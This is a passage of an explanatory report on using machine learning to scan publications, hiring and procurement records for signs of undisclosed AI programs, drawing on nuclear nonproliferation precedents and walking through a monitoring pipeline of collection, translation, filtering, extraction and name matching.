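# Machine-learning monitoring of publications, hiring and procurement for signs of hidden AI programs

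## What counts as a hidden AI program, and what traces could it leave?

Machine-learning monitoring of public records is the use of software to search scientific papers, patents, job advertisements, career profiles and government purchasing notices for signs of AI work that its owner has not disclosed. "Machine learning" here means that the software learns from examples which documents deserve a closer look, because the records run to many millions and no team of analysts could read them all. The method is a branch of open-source intelligence: findings drawn from material that anyone can lawfully obtain. (The term has nothing to do with open-source software.)

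The software looks for indirect signals, which are traces of a program in records made for another purpose. For example, a military institute that advertises for a supplier of AI chips wants a good price, but it has to reveal something about its plans so that suppliers know what to offer.

### What frontier AI takes to build

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. Training such a model is a computation that can run for months on a very large number of specialized chips. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the computing used for frontier language models has grown by a factor of five each year since 2020, and that training costs have grown by a factor of three and a half each year. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia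 chip the industry uses as a standard measure. The biggest sites draw close to a gigawatt of power, roughly what a million US homes use, and take about two years to build.

Besides chips and power, a developer needs data and skilled people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier development.

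The final training run is also a small part of the effort to develop a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only a tenth going to the final runs for released models and the rest to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A hidden program at the frontier would therefore have to buy, hire and experiment for a long time before it had a finished model to conceal, which is the main reason to expect a paper trail.

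The chance that a program leaves public traces falls quickly as the program gets smaller. Scher cites a calculation that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and regards a cluster of that size as effectively undetectable. An organization can buy eight chips without a public tender or a recruitment drive. A search of public records therefore might find a large program, but has very little chance of finding a small team with a good idea.

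### Three meanings of "hidden program"

The phrase covers situations that have little in common apart from the concealment.

A hidden AI program can be a secret state project, in which a military or another arm of government builds or uses advanced AI and conceals this from other states. Scher describes the extreme version, a "secret Manhattan Project" with excellent security and perhaps its own data centers. Outsiders may not know such a project exists, so a searcher would first have to find the organization. In a less extreme version, outsiders know about the military unit but not what it does with AI. Researchers have learned most about this version, mainly from the Chinese military's public tenders.

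A hidden AI program can also be an unannounced model inside a known company. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic described an internal model that it had no plan to release and that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its best existing model. This is a borderline case because Anthropic itself disclosed the model. If it hadn't, outsiders would have had to guess from its spending and hiring, and its silence would not necessarily have broken any rule.

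Lastly, a hidden AI program can mean work that breaches an agreement. This meaning is hypothetical for now, and it depends entirely on what the agreement forbids or requires its parties to declare. A training run that is ordinary business today could be a violation once the agreement is signed. The violator might be a state, a company or, as Scher adds, a few academics acting out of conviction. Some violators might even publish their results on principle, and a search of public papers would then find them easily.

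Evidence for one kind of hidden AI program is seldom evidence for another. A naval institute's request for bids on a language model to sort its documents is good evidence of military use of AI but almost no evidence of a secret frontier model. Much discussion of "secret AI programs" carelessly treats evidence of the first as evidence of the second.

### Who monitors, when there is no treaty to enforce

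No treaty now limits frontier AI. The closest is the Council of Europe's (2024) framework convention on AI and human rights, which would do little against a hidden program even if every state joined. Article 3 excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use, and it does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. As of October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories, including the United States but not China, and only the European Union had ratified the convention.

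In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). Researchers have published detailed proposals for verification, which means checking whether parties keep to an agreement, but Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both Washington and Beijing at present.

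For now, the monitoring serves other customers. Intelligence agencies want to know what rivals can do. Export-control officials want to know whether restricted AI chips are reaching foreign buyers despite US rules that ban some sales and require licences for others. Academics and policy institutes want to describe national AI programs that governments describe badly or not at all. These users can tolerate different amounts of error. An intelligence analyst may request a satellite picture on a hunch, but an official who wants to cut a company off from US goods needs a case that will survive a challenge.

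Analysts have used procurement records, budgets, regulatory filings and changes of personnel for decades to detect insider trading and procurement fraud, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out. Such material can reveal only a limited amount about AI. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states have no reliable way to learn in detail what computations another state runs, though methods that don't need that state's cooperation can help them see the broad shape of its activities, such as its investment in computing and power.

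### The records

Monitoring relies mostly on six kinds of record. Who writes each one, and why, determines what the writer would be willing to leave out.

| Record | Who writes it | Why it is public | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research paper | The researchers | Careers and reputations depend on publication | Within days of completion as a preprint (a version posted before review); often a year or more after the work in a journal |
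| Patent application | The inventor's employer and its attorneys | The law grants exclusive rights in exchange for disclosure | Normally 18 months after the first filing |
| Job advertisement | The employer or a recruiter | Applicants have to find it | Before the work starts; often gone once somebody takes the job |
| Career profile | The employee, on a networking site or a staff page | It attracts employers and colleagues | Days to years after a change of job, as the person pleases |
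| Tender (a notice inviting offers) | The buying office | Procurement rules usually require open competition, and competition lowers the price | Weeks or months before delivery |
| Award notice (a notice naming the winner, often with the price) | The buying office | Losing bidders and auditors can check the decision | Usually weeks or months after the choice of supplier |

Job advertisements and tenders appear early, but they are evidence of intentions. An employer may fail to fill the post and a buyer may cancel the purchase, so a tender without a matching award notice does not show that anyone bought anything. Papers and patents appear later and describe work already done. A patent application normally stays unpublished for eighteen months, which is a long time in this field. At the growth rate Epoch AI gives, the computing used for a frontier model rises about elevenfold in that time.

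Some of these records are also easier to suppress than others. A security officer can vet an institute's papers before publication, but it is harder to control what several hundred employees write about themselves, some of them after they have left. Procurement records fall somewhere in between, because a buying office has to tell suppliers enough to get usable offers.

Other documents, when they exist, can also provide indirect signals. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their listing documents showed that they had spent $141 million and $216 million, respectively, on computing for research and development over roughly a year. Denain and Wu compared those totals with an estimate of what it had cost to train the models each company had released. The released models accounted for about 23 percent of MiniMax's spending and 12 percent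 of Z.ai's. The documents thus revealed the size of a large body of work that neither company had announced model by model.

The totals don't show what that work consisted of, and most of it may well have been routine experiments. The figures were also old when they came out, since Z.ai's covered the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. They were incomplete too, because Z.ai's total included fees paid to outside computing providers but not spending on its own hardware. Every record in the table has similar faults.

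### Presence, absence and change

A signal can take three forms, and each depends on a different piece of background knowledge.

*Presence* is something in the record that should not be there, such as a request for offers on several hundred AI chips from a research institute with no declared AI work. To call this odd, the analyst needs a fairly good idea of what the institute normally does. Innocent explanations (a weather model, a purchase on behalf of a neighboring university) are often correct.

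*Absence* is the lack of an expected trace, as when a group of specialists who published every few months all stop publishing at about the same time. It is informative only where publication is the norm. Frontier developers no longer routinely publish many technical details, so a company's silence about how it trained its latest model is weak evidence of anything. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* urges employees of frontier companies to press for a return to sharing such information publicly.

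*Change* is a departure from a baseline, the usual level of some activity, as when a laboratory that advertised five engineering posts a month advertises forty. In AI, the baseline itself moves. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, so a buyer whose orders double in a year is growing more slowly than the market. Hiring may fall instead. Scher expects AI systems to do a growing share of AI research, perhaps all of it, and a program that needs fewer people will advertise fewer posts.

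### How to judge a search

This monitoring usually relies on a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories such as "AI-related" and "not AI-related". Spam filters are a familiar example, and they can illustrate the terms people use to judge classifiers.

Suppose 1,000 messages arrive and 20 of them are junk. The *base rate*, meaning how common real cases are among everything searched, is 2 percent. A spam filter flags 30 messages, of which 18 are junk. Its *recall*, the share of real cases that it finds, is 18 out of 20, or 90 percent. Its *precision*, the share of flagged messages that are real cases, is 18 out of 30, or 60 percent. The other 12 are *false positives*, ordinary messages flagged as junk.

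If someone who gets only 2 junk messages in 1,000 uses the same filter, it catches both and again wrongly flags about 12 ordinary messages as junk. The filter's error rate on ordinary messages hasn't changed, but precision falls from 60 percent to about 14 percent (2 in 14) because the base rate of junk is lower. Hidden AI programs are presumably much rarer among the world's tenders and job advertisements than junk is in anyone's mail.

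The owner of the mailbox can measure the filter's recall by reading all 1,000 messages and counting the junk it missed. Analysts can estimate recall for a classifier that picks out AI-related tenders by having people read and label a sample. Nobody can do this for hidden programs, because there is no list of the programs a search should have found.

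## What did nuclear inspectors learn from reading open sources?

The search for hidden nuclear weapons programs is the closest precedent for this kind of monitoring. Several governments have hidden such programs, and some were later exposed. Analysts have spent decades working out what traces these programs leave in the public record.

### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist and Red Army lieutenant, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign scientific journals. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin urging work on a Soviet bomb, according to Scientific Russia's biography *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. This is probably the best-known case of someone inferring a secret program from missing publications.

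Flyorov knew the field well enough to notice the gap. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them. He also campaigned to revive the stalled Soviet uranium work. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* describes a wartime seminar at which he argued for this, and a letter to his former chief, Igor Kurchatov, with pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb.

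Physicists, not governments, were largely responsible for the silence he noticed. Weart, in *Scientists with a secret*, published in 1976, traced it to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York. Fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, could power a bomb if each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits. In early 1939 Szilard tried to persuade laboratories outside the dictatorships to withhold their results on how many neutrons were released. British physicists promised support and a group at Columbia University delayed its papers, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused, partly because of a mistaken press report that Americans had already announced the key finding. Both groups published in April, and the French results soon prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

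The second attempt worked. Around June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled everything that American physicists published on the subject, passing the harmless papers and holding back the rest. This was easier because nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor, John Tate of the *Physical Review*.

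The secrecy protected some valuable facts. That spring Enrico Fermi had reluctantly agreed not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists got this measurement wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of.

However, American journals went quiet before the United States had a serious bomb project, so their silence was not proof of one. Breit's committee had no government participation, and in April 1940 the US government's own uranium committee was still almost inactive. In Britain, France and Germany, scientists had stopped publishing on anything remotely military when war broke out in September 1939. In the autumn of 1940, a reader who reasoned as Flyorov did would have been wrong, or at least early, about the Americans. The missing papers were good evidence that physicists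 thought fission was dangerous, but they did not show how far anyone had got.

Flyorov's influence is also easy to overrate. According to the museum's biography, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Other Soviet scientists had raised the alarm earlier, using papers that did appear. Maslov (1941), in *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*, relied on recent research, most of it published abroad, to propose military uses to the defence commissar. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, attributes Stalin's decision to start a small program, in late 1942 or early 1943, to pressure from scientists and to intelligence reports on the secret Anglo-American project, in its introduction to a 1944 letter from Kurchatov to the secret police chief, Lavrenti Beria. Flyorov himself came back from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the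 Western work. His inference was a good reason to investigate further, but other sources were needed to confirm it.

### The Agency after Iraq

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use their nuclear material for peaceful purposes. For most of its history, its inspectors concentrated on declared material. In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running an undeclared weapons program. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, describes this episode as an example of "the challenge of completeness" (NTI (2020)). Inspectors could confirm that everything a state declared was correct and still miss what it had left out.

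The Agency responded with a reform effort called Programme 93+2 and then with the Model Additional Protocol, which its board approved in May 1997. The IAEA describes the protocol's principal aim as providing assurance about both declared and possible undeclared activities. A state that accepts it must describe all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle (the chain of processes from uranium ore to spent fuel) and give inspectors wider access. Analysts could also compare these longer declarations with the scientific literature.

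To make the comparison, analysts need to know what to look for. During Programme 93+2 the Agency began writing an encyclopedia of the fuel cycle, called the Physical Model. It has a volume for each major step, such as mining, uranium enrichment, fuel fabrication, reactors, and the reprocessing of used fuel. A state that wants a bomb must complete some sequence of these steps. *Reorganizing the Physical Model to Enhance Its Value to the IAEA* (Reed and Feldman, 2021) explains that each volume lists equipment, materials and techniques as indicators of its step. Agency staff and consultants rate every indicator strong, medium or weak according to how specific it is to that step.

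Suppose a state has declared no enrichment work, but researchers at one of its institutes publish on the stresses in fast-spinning carbon-fiber tubes, and a trading firm in the same city asks for offers on a filament-winding machine. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, can have carbon-fiber rotors, and filament-winding machines can make those rotors. The paper could be about flywheels and the machine could be for making pressure tanks, but both also fit rotor production, so an analyst would have a reason to ask the state about them or look for more evidence.

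Specificity is a crude measure, though, and Reed and Feldman propose two more. The first is how necessary an indicator is. Centrifuge rotors can also be made of maraging steel, a very strong alloy, so a state that never buys carbon fiber may still be building centrifuges. The second is how relevant an indicator is to nuclear work in general. Uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin, appears in several steps, so finding it doesn't show which step is under way, but an inspector who found it undeclared would always want to know why it was there.

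*Updating the Physical Model for Open Source Analysis* (Feldman and Reed, 2017) describes how the Agency's open-source analysts use these indicators to collect and review material. The lists supply search terms for scientific papers and help trade specialists judge whether an item on the market could have a nuclear use. A literal translation of "reactor" would miss relevant documents in some languages, where the usual word is closer to "pile". The Agency also uses software to map who works with whom. *IAEA, PNNL Discuss Analytical Models for Nonproliferation* (Tabirian, 2015) reports a talk by Regine Schuler, an Agency analyst, who described a program that extracts authors, titles and affiliations from technical papers and looks for clusters of links.

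Outsiders can't easily tell how often open sources have led inspectors to an undeclared activity, because the Agency keeps its evaluations of individual states confidential. *Signals in the Noise*, a 2021 report, found that tight resources and bureaucracy limited the Agency's use of newer kinds of data. A state can also plant misleading material, and Open Nuclear Network's *Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation* includes scientific literature among the sources at risk.

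### Finding front companies in shipping records

*Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a non-profit that uses public data to investigate security threats. The project tested whether analysts could use commercial shipping records to find front companies that buy for nuclear weapons programs. These records name the sender and receiver of each shipment. C4ADS held more than 800 million of them from ten providers.

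Flagging shipments whose product codes matched an export-control list was of little use for finding new suspects, because the codes are too broad to separate nuclear goods from ordinary ones. The team therefore looked at trading partners. It started with companies that governments had already named, identified all of their foreign suppliers, and then searched for other companies in the same country that bought from those suppliers.

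C4ADS tested the approach on Pakistan, starting with 55 organizations that the US and Japanese governments had identified as buying for the country's nuclear program. Through their suppliers, analysts found 3,080 more companies in records of about 36,000 shipments, then used network measures and manual research to judge which were most suspicious. During the research, the US Commerce Department added at least six companies that C4ADS had rated as particularly high-risk to its Entity List, which names foreign organizations that need a licence to receive controlled US goods.

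That is a real result, but six out of 3,080 is only about one in 500. Some of the other companies may also have deserved listing. Still, a shared supplier is a weak clue, and most of the useful work was in the later ranking and investigation. The Commerce Department's later listings are also less independent confirmation than they seem, because Commerce supplied part of the list that the search started from. They partly show that C4ADS had learned to pick the kind of company that Commerce picks.

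The manual work took too long for continuous monitoring, so the team tried two kinds of machine learning.

The first dealt with names. A company may appear in one record as "Big Technology Electronics Co., Ltd." and in another as "Big Tech Electric", so a search for one name will miss the other. Deciding which names refer to the same organization is called entity resolution. The team used a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, and trained it on shipments by known companies and many unlabelled shipments. The model also used addresses, goods and trading partners, so it could recognize a company even when its name was misspelled. It roughly doubled the number of shipments flagged for known companies, adding about 12,000, and saved analysts an estimated 200 hours.

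In one weekly batch of 6,179 new shipments, the model flagged 46. Analysts reviewed them in about an hour and rejected two, a precision of 96 percent. That figure applies only to recognizing companies already on the list. The model was poor at finding new ones, and a shipment to a listed company may be harmless.

The second model, meant to find new suspects, was an autoencoder, which learns to compress records and then rebuild them. The team trained it on every shipment except those by companies with reported links to a weapons program, so it became good at rebuilding ordinary trade. The team then ran it on all the data, and analysts looked first at the shipments it rebuilt worst, because those were least like ordinary trade.

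The autoencoder produced 50 leads from 4.3 million rows of data, and the Commerce Department later listed four of the companies. One lead was a company about half an hour's drive from an enrichment plant, with no trace online or in corporate registries. It had imported lathes, ball bearings, heat exchangers and measuring devices. The zoom method would have missed it because it had no recorded trade with any known suspect, though US authorities later acted against two of its foreign suppliers. Even in this case, the records described the goods too vaguely to establish whether they were controlled.

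Four listings from 50 leads is a much better yield than the zoom method's raw output, and 50 companies are few enough for analysts to check. But the autoencoder's training data included any front companies that nobody had yet reported, as examples of normal trade. If there were many of them, the model would have learned to treat them as ordinary. It also flags companies that are merely unusual.

*Signals in the Noise* acknowledges that coverage varies by country and that governments may restrict access to trade records or remove details from them. It still suggests that proliferators may one day be unable to evade detection. The ten or so listings cannot support that forecast, because nobody knows how many front companies the search missed.

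### Machine learning on nuclear papers

Similar work on scientific papers began earlier. *Analyzing scientific networks for nuclear capabilities assessment* (Kas, Khadka and colleagues, 2012) used the links between scientists to describe countries' nuclear capabilities and relative positions. Much of the later research comes from the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and it shows fairly clearly what software can and cannot extract from these papers.

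Sorting papers by subject is the easiest task. For *NukeLM*, Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021) further trained an existing language model to guess hidden words in about 1.5 million abstracts from the US Department of Energy. One test sentence described "heavy ___" as the key to a type of reactor. Before this training, a small general-purpose model ranked "metal" first and gave the right answer, "water", a probability of 13 percent. After the training, the same model gave "water" a probability of 96 percent.

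Burke and colleagues then trained their largest model, NukeLM, to decide whether an abstract concerned the nuclear fuel cycle, which they defined using the steps of the IAEA's Physical Model. NukeLM reached a precision of 83 percent and a recall of 80 percent. The same model without the nuclear training reached 80 and 77 percent. NukeLM's accuracy was 96 percent, but a program that labeled every abstract irrelevant would have scored 88 percent, because only about 12 percent of the abstracts concerned the fuel cycle. Among 1,000 abstracts, about 117 would be relevant. NukeLM would find 94 of them, miss 23 and wrongly flag 20 others.

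A current language model would probably do better. The task itself is the more serious limit. NukeLM sorts documents by topic, and every document in the test was an openly catalogued abstract. The subject category for military technology and weaponry did not count as relevant. Burke and colleagues note that developing or transferring nuclear technology is not in itself a sign of bad intent.

In *Learning Global Proliferation Expertise Evolution Using AI-Driven Analytics and Public Information* (2022), Glenski, Ayton and colleagues tried to cover the world's nuclear literature. They searched nine sources with 638 terms in English, Russian, Korean and Arabic, and collected more than four terabytes of text. Much of it was irrelevant. Software grouped the papers by topic and experts removed the unrelated groups, which shrank the four largest collections by between 41 and 78 percent. The team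 dropped one source, the biology archive bioRxiv, presumably because biologists use "nuclear" to refer to the nuclei of cells. Software also suggested which authors' names belonged to the same person, but people had to check the doubtful cases.

The result was a very large map of who publishes what, where and with whom. It could show, for example, that papers linked to Iran used "denuclearization" in contexts close to "warhead" and "deterrence" around the time of the 2015 nuclear deal. Finding such a pattern is a long way from detecting a program. The search also included no Persian terms, although Iran was one of the six countries the team examined.

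*Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities* (Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues, 2023) is the most useful study here because it compared nuclear science with AI directly. The researchers trained a model on past papers to predict who would work with whom, at which institution and on what subject. For each prediction, the model ranked 201 candidates, one of them correct. Its score was the average of 1 divided by the correct candidate's rank, so ranking it first earned 1 and ranking it second earned 0.5.

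| Prediction | Nuclear papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Which scientists will work together | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Which institution a scientist will work with | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Which subject a scientist will work on | 0.22 | 0.53 |

Nuclear collaborations were easier to predict because the same people kept working together. In one of the two nuclear collections, more than 95 percent of collaborations were between established authors, and only 7 percent of the links to be predicted involved a person, institution or subject new to the model. The figure was 36 percent in a collection of computational linguistics papers.

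Part of this contrast comes from how Horawalavithana and colleagues chose their data. They kept only nuclear authors with at least 20 papers in one database, or 15 in the other, which removed most newcomers. The true difference between the fields is probably smaller. The model also did worst on nuclear collaborations from China. Because it was trained and scored on publications, its results don't cover scientists who stop publishing.

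### What carries over to AI

The data-cleaning methods carry over to AI monitoring almost unchanged. Chinese tenders and AI papers also contain variant names, duplicate records and irrelevant matches, and software can deal with most of them if people check the rest. The zoom method should also work for restricted AI chips, because some of the buyers are already on the Entity List and the search can start from them, but nobody has a comparable list of hidden frontier AI programs.

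A map of necessary steps carries over less well to AI. Listing what a frontier AI program needs (chips, power, data, engineers) would be easy, but almost every item would be rated "weak". AI has no equivalent of uranium hexafluoride, whose undeclared presence would always interest an inspector. The closest thing is a very large order of AI chips, which cloud companies routinely place. A secret program can use the same chips and hire the same engineers as a company building a commercial chatbot. The map would also go out of date quickly. The Agency drafted the Physical Model in the late 1990s and revised only some volumes in the following decade, which was tolerable for nuclear engineering but would be far too slow for AI.

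AI papers are also harder to identify by vocabulary than nuclear papers. Horawalavithana and colleagues picked out nuclear papers with terms such as "plutonium", "spent fuel" and "enriched uranium", while their AI terms included "fair", "causal", "clustering" and "transparent". These AI terms can work within a collection of computational linguistics papers, but in a general database they would also match much of social science. More technical terms such as "reinforcement learning" are better at finding AI work, but they don't distinguish secret work from civil work.

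The contrast with nuclear work is only partial. Lathes and ball bearings are ordinary goods too, and *Signals in the Noise* got its leads from the pattern of trade around them. Similar leads may be available for AI when a buyer's other purchases, location or partners don't fit its stated business. But the nuclear analysts had a body of confirmed cases from which to learn what a suspicious pattern looked like. Inspectors could also use the declarations that states make to the Agency, and no state makes such a declaration about AI.

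Flyorov's method is probably the hardest to transfer to AI. He was reading a small field in which scientists normally published everything, so it was easy to notice when a whole subject suddenly disappeared. Statistical tests can now detect a sudden stop in publication, but they are of little use for frontier AI companies, which already keep many technical details secret.

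## How does software turn millions of documents into a short list of suspects?

A monitoring system collects public documents, translates them and discards those with no relevant keyword. It then identifies which of the rest concern AI and extracts facts such as the buyer and the price. Next, it matches names that belong to the same person or organization, links the records, ranks the results and passes the top of the list to human analysts. Mistakes accumulate from step to step, and a document lost at an early step never reaches the later ones.

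Suppose a Chinese procurement website carries a notice titled "Purchase of computing equipment". Unit 00417 of the armed forces wants 40 servers, each with eight accelerator cards (boards that carry AI chips), delivered to 12 Songhe Road in a provincial city. The notice gives the budget as "8,000" and lists an Engineer Wang as the contact, with a phone number. The notice is invented, including the unit, address and names.

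### Collection and translation

A crawler, a program that visits web pages and saves copies, has to reach the notice before the website removes it. *A Cascaded Unsupervised-Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement* (2026) describes an Ecuadorian project, Kapak, whose crawlers save procurement records continuously so that irregular changes don't destroy the originals. The website in the example takes the notice down after six days. A crawler that visits daily would save a dated copy, but one that visits monthly would probably miss the notice.

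Even pages that stay online may be impossible to collect. *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (Fukada and Mizuno, 2026) used a language model to map trade between Chinese companies, but could fetch and process only 8,419 of 12,704 web pages. Paywalls, logins and rules against crawlers are common obstacles. Missing pages matter most when analysts study change over time, because a crawler failure looks the same in the data as a stop in purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a Georgetown University study of military contracts, lacked a set of notices from early 2023 and could draw no firm conclusions about the monthly trend. Where notices have serial numbers, analysts can use gaps in the sequence to estimate roughly how many the crawler missed.

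Machine translation preserves a document's subject better than it preserves names. She, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I*, used Google Translate on the titles, abstracts and keywords of 65,241 Chinese physics papers. They measured how similar each pair of papers was in Chinese and in English, and the two sets of scores had a 0.89 correlation. But they didn't trust Google Translate with the authors' names, because it often handles Chinese names badly.

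Addresses have this problem too. Songhe can mean "pine crane", so a translator may write "Songhe Road" in one document and "Pine Crane Road" in another, and a search for matching addresses will then fail. It is safer to search and match in the original characters and translate only for the analyst.

### Deciding what is relevant

A keyword filter takes so little computing that it can run on every document. It should be broad, because later steps can remove an irrelevant document but can't recover a lost one. McFaul and colleagues used a list of title words that included terms as general as "data" and "experiment". The title of the invented tender mentions neither AI nor data, so a filter that searches only titles might well drop it. A filter that searches the whole notice will find the accelerator cards.

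To estimate how much a filter misses, someone has to read a sample of what it rejected. Suppose it rejects 950,000 of a million notices. An analyst reads 1,000 of the rejected notices, chosen at random, and finds two that the filter should have kept. That suggests it wrongly rejected about 1,900 notices, but because the sample contained only two, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a few hundred to nearly 7,000.

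A classifier or a language model then screens the remaining documents. The Georgetown team had a small OpenAI model classify each notice, and a person decided the cases where the model and the keywords disagreed. This saves a lot of reading, but nobody routinely checks the notices where both make the same mistake. A random sample of cases where the two agreed, labeled by people who can't see the software's answers, would show how often that happens.

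The results also depend on the question put to the model. Asking "Is this related to AI?" will bring in drones, virtual-reality headsets and translation software. A narrower question, such as "Does this buyer want hardware that could train a large model?", will return far fewer notices, and the invented tender would be among them.

### Extracting the facts

The software now fills in a form for each notice with the buyer, supplier, item, quantity, price and date. Two figures in the invented tender are easy to misread. Forty servers with eight cards each make 320 chips, but a careless reading gives 40 or 8. The budget is listed as "8,000" in a table whose heading says that amounts are in units of 10,000 yuan, as is common in Chinese documents. The real budget is therefore 80 million yuan, or roughly $11 million, but if the software misses the heading, it records 8,000 yuan, or roughly $1,100.

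Official records contain similar mistakes before any software reads them. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (Babarytskyi, Bilova and Babarytskyi, 2026) looked for odd prices among 16,103 food purchases in Ukraine's public procurement system. In a labeled sample of 400 purchases, 54 prices counted as real anomalies, and 31 of these were data errors, such as a total entered as a unit price or grams confused with kilograms.

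The most detailed recent measurements of extraction by language models come from tests on scientific papers. *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction* (Tan, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 52 papers. It scored their answers with F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 only if both are perfect. The table shows averages over the five models.

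| Task | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Find one fact | The country of a study | 64 to 66 (F1) |
| Find several facts that belong together | A population with its own sample size | About 43 (F1) |
| Compute a total or list over about ten papers, study descriptions | The number of countries covered | 39 percent exactly right |
| Compute a total or list over about ten papers, variables and methods | The number of different variables | 2 percent exactly right |

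The models usually found the right items but often matched them incorrectly. In a tender with several lots, the equivalent mistake is to give one supplier another supplier's price. The last two rows suggest that a model may give the wrong answer when asked how many chips the Chinese military bought last year, since a single missed or duplicated purchase makes the total wrong.

These scores probably understate what a good system could do today. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4, the models had no tools, and some "errors" were just answers less detailed than the marking key. When Tan and colleagues accepted those answers, the score for linked facts about study populations rose from 43 to 71. Tenders are also shorter and more uniform than papers. The Georgetown team, which extracted suppliers and prices from military notices, checked some results by hand but gives no error rate in its account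 of the method.

A published error rate can also mislead, depending on what it counts. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) includes a scheme for scoring the extraction of chemical compositions from patents, which counts both correct individual facts and patents whose entire record is correct. If software gets each of six fields right 95 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, only about 74 percent of its records are entirely correct.

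### Matching people

The archive in the example also contains a paper about training language models on several hundred chips. One author is a Wang Wei of the Songhe Institute of Information Systems. Is this the Engineer Wang in the tender?

A Chinese author's name is almost no help in identifying the person. She and colleagues report that the 100 most common Chinese family names cover about 87 percent of the population. International databases usually give Chinese names in pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters, which merges many names written with different characters. For example, 王伟, 王威 and 王维 all become "Wang Wei". The 81,177 different names in their collection of physics papers shrank to 68,601 in pinyin. One person may also appear under several names because spelling systems differ. The family name 张 is Zhang in pinyin but often Chang in Taiwan and Cheung in Hong Kong.

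Entity resolution can fail by *splitting* one person into several profiles or by *lumping* several people into one. In a search for hidden programs, splitting can make researchers seem to have stopped publishing when they have only changed employers or the spelling of their names. Lumping can make two ordinary careers look like a single suspicious one, such as that of a naval engineer who has taken up language models. Porter (2026) points out in *What It Costs to Trust a Source* that lumping is harder to notice, because someone eventually notices a missing paper, while a profile that includes another person's work just looks fuller.

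Both errors are common in the databases that analysts would use. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a profile for "Xiaohong Chen" with 19,030 publications in OpenAlex, a large open index of research. Porter compared OpenAlex and a rival index, Dimensions, with 30 institutions' records of their own researchers. The records confirmed 50.4 percent of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to the researchers and 69.6 percent of those that Dimensions attributed to them. Porter works for the company that owns Dimensions, and an unconfirmed paper may just be missing from an institution's records. Even so, analysts should check a profile before using it to accuse a scientist.

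Software can tell authors apart better if it uses more than the name. She and colleagues treated two authors with the same name as one person if they shared a co-author, had similar affiliations or wrote about very similar subjects, or if one cited the other. On 80 test pairs, precision was 100 percent and recall was 80 percent with Chinese characters, compared with 95 and 82 percent with pinyin. The pinyin figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because every test pair had identical characters and the test therefore left out names that match only in pinyin.

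Results elsewhere depend heavily on the data. The review *Recent Developments in Deep Learning-based Author Name Disambiguation* (2025) lists F1 scores from 63 to 90 for different methods on data from one academic search service. *LEAD* (2025) reports 94.7 for a method that combines a language model with evidence from links between authors.

*Cross-Source Reasoning-based Correction for Author Name Disambiguation* (2026) found general-purpose language models, used on their own, weaker at this task than models trained specially for it. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026) gave 372 doubtful pairs of transportation researchers to two of Anthropic's Claude models, which agreed on only 42 percent of them. Both labeled seven of the pairs as the same person with high confidence, and six of those were correct. The seventh pair, Jeongheon Kim and Jaeik Kim, are different people who share co-authors. This kind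 of mistake is a particular danger in a search for secret laboratories, because colleagues in a small, closed group tend to have the same co-authors.

### Matching units and companies

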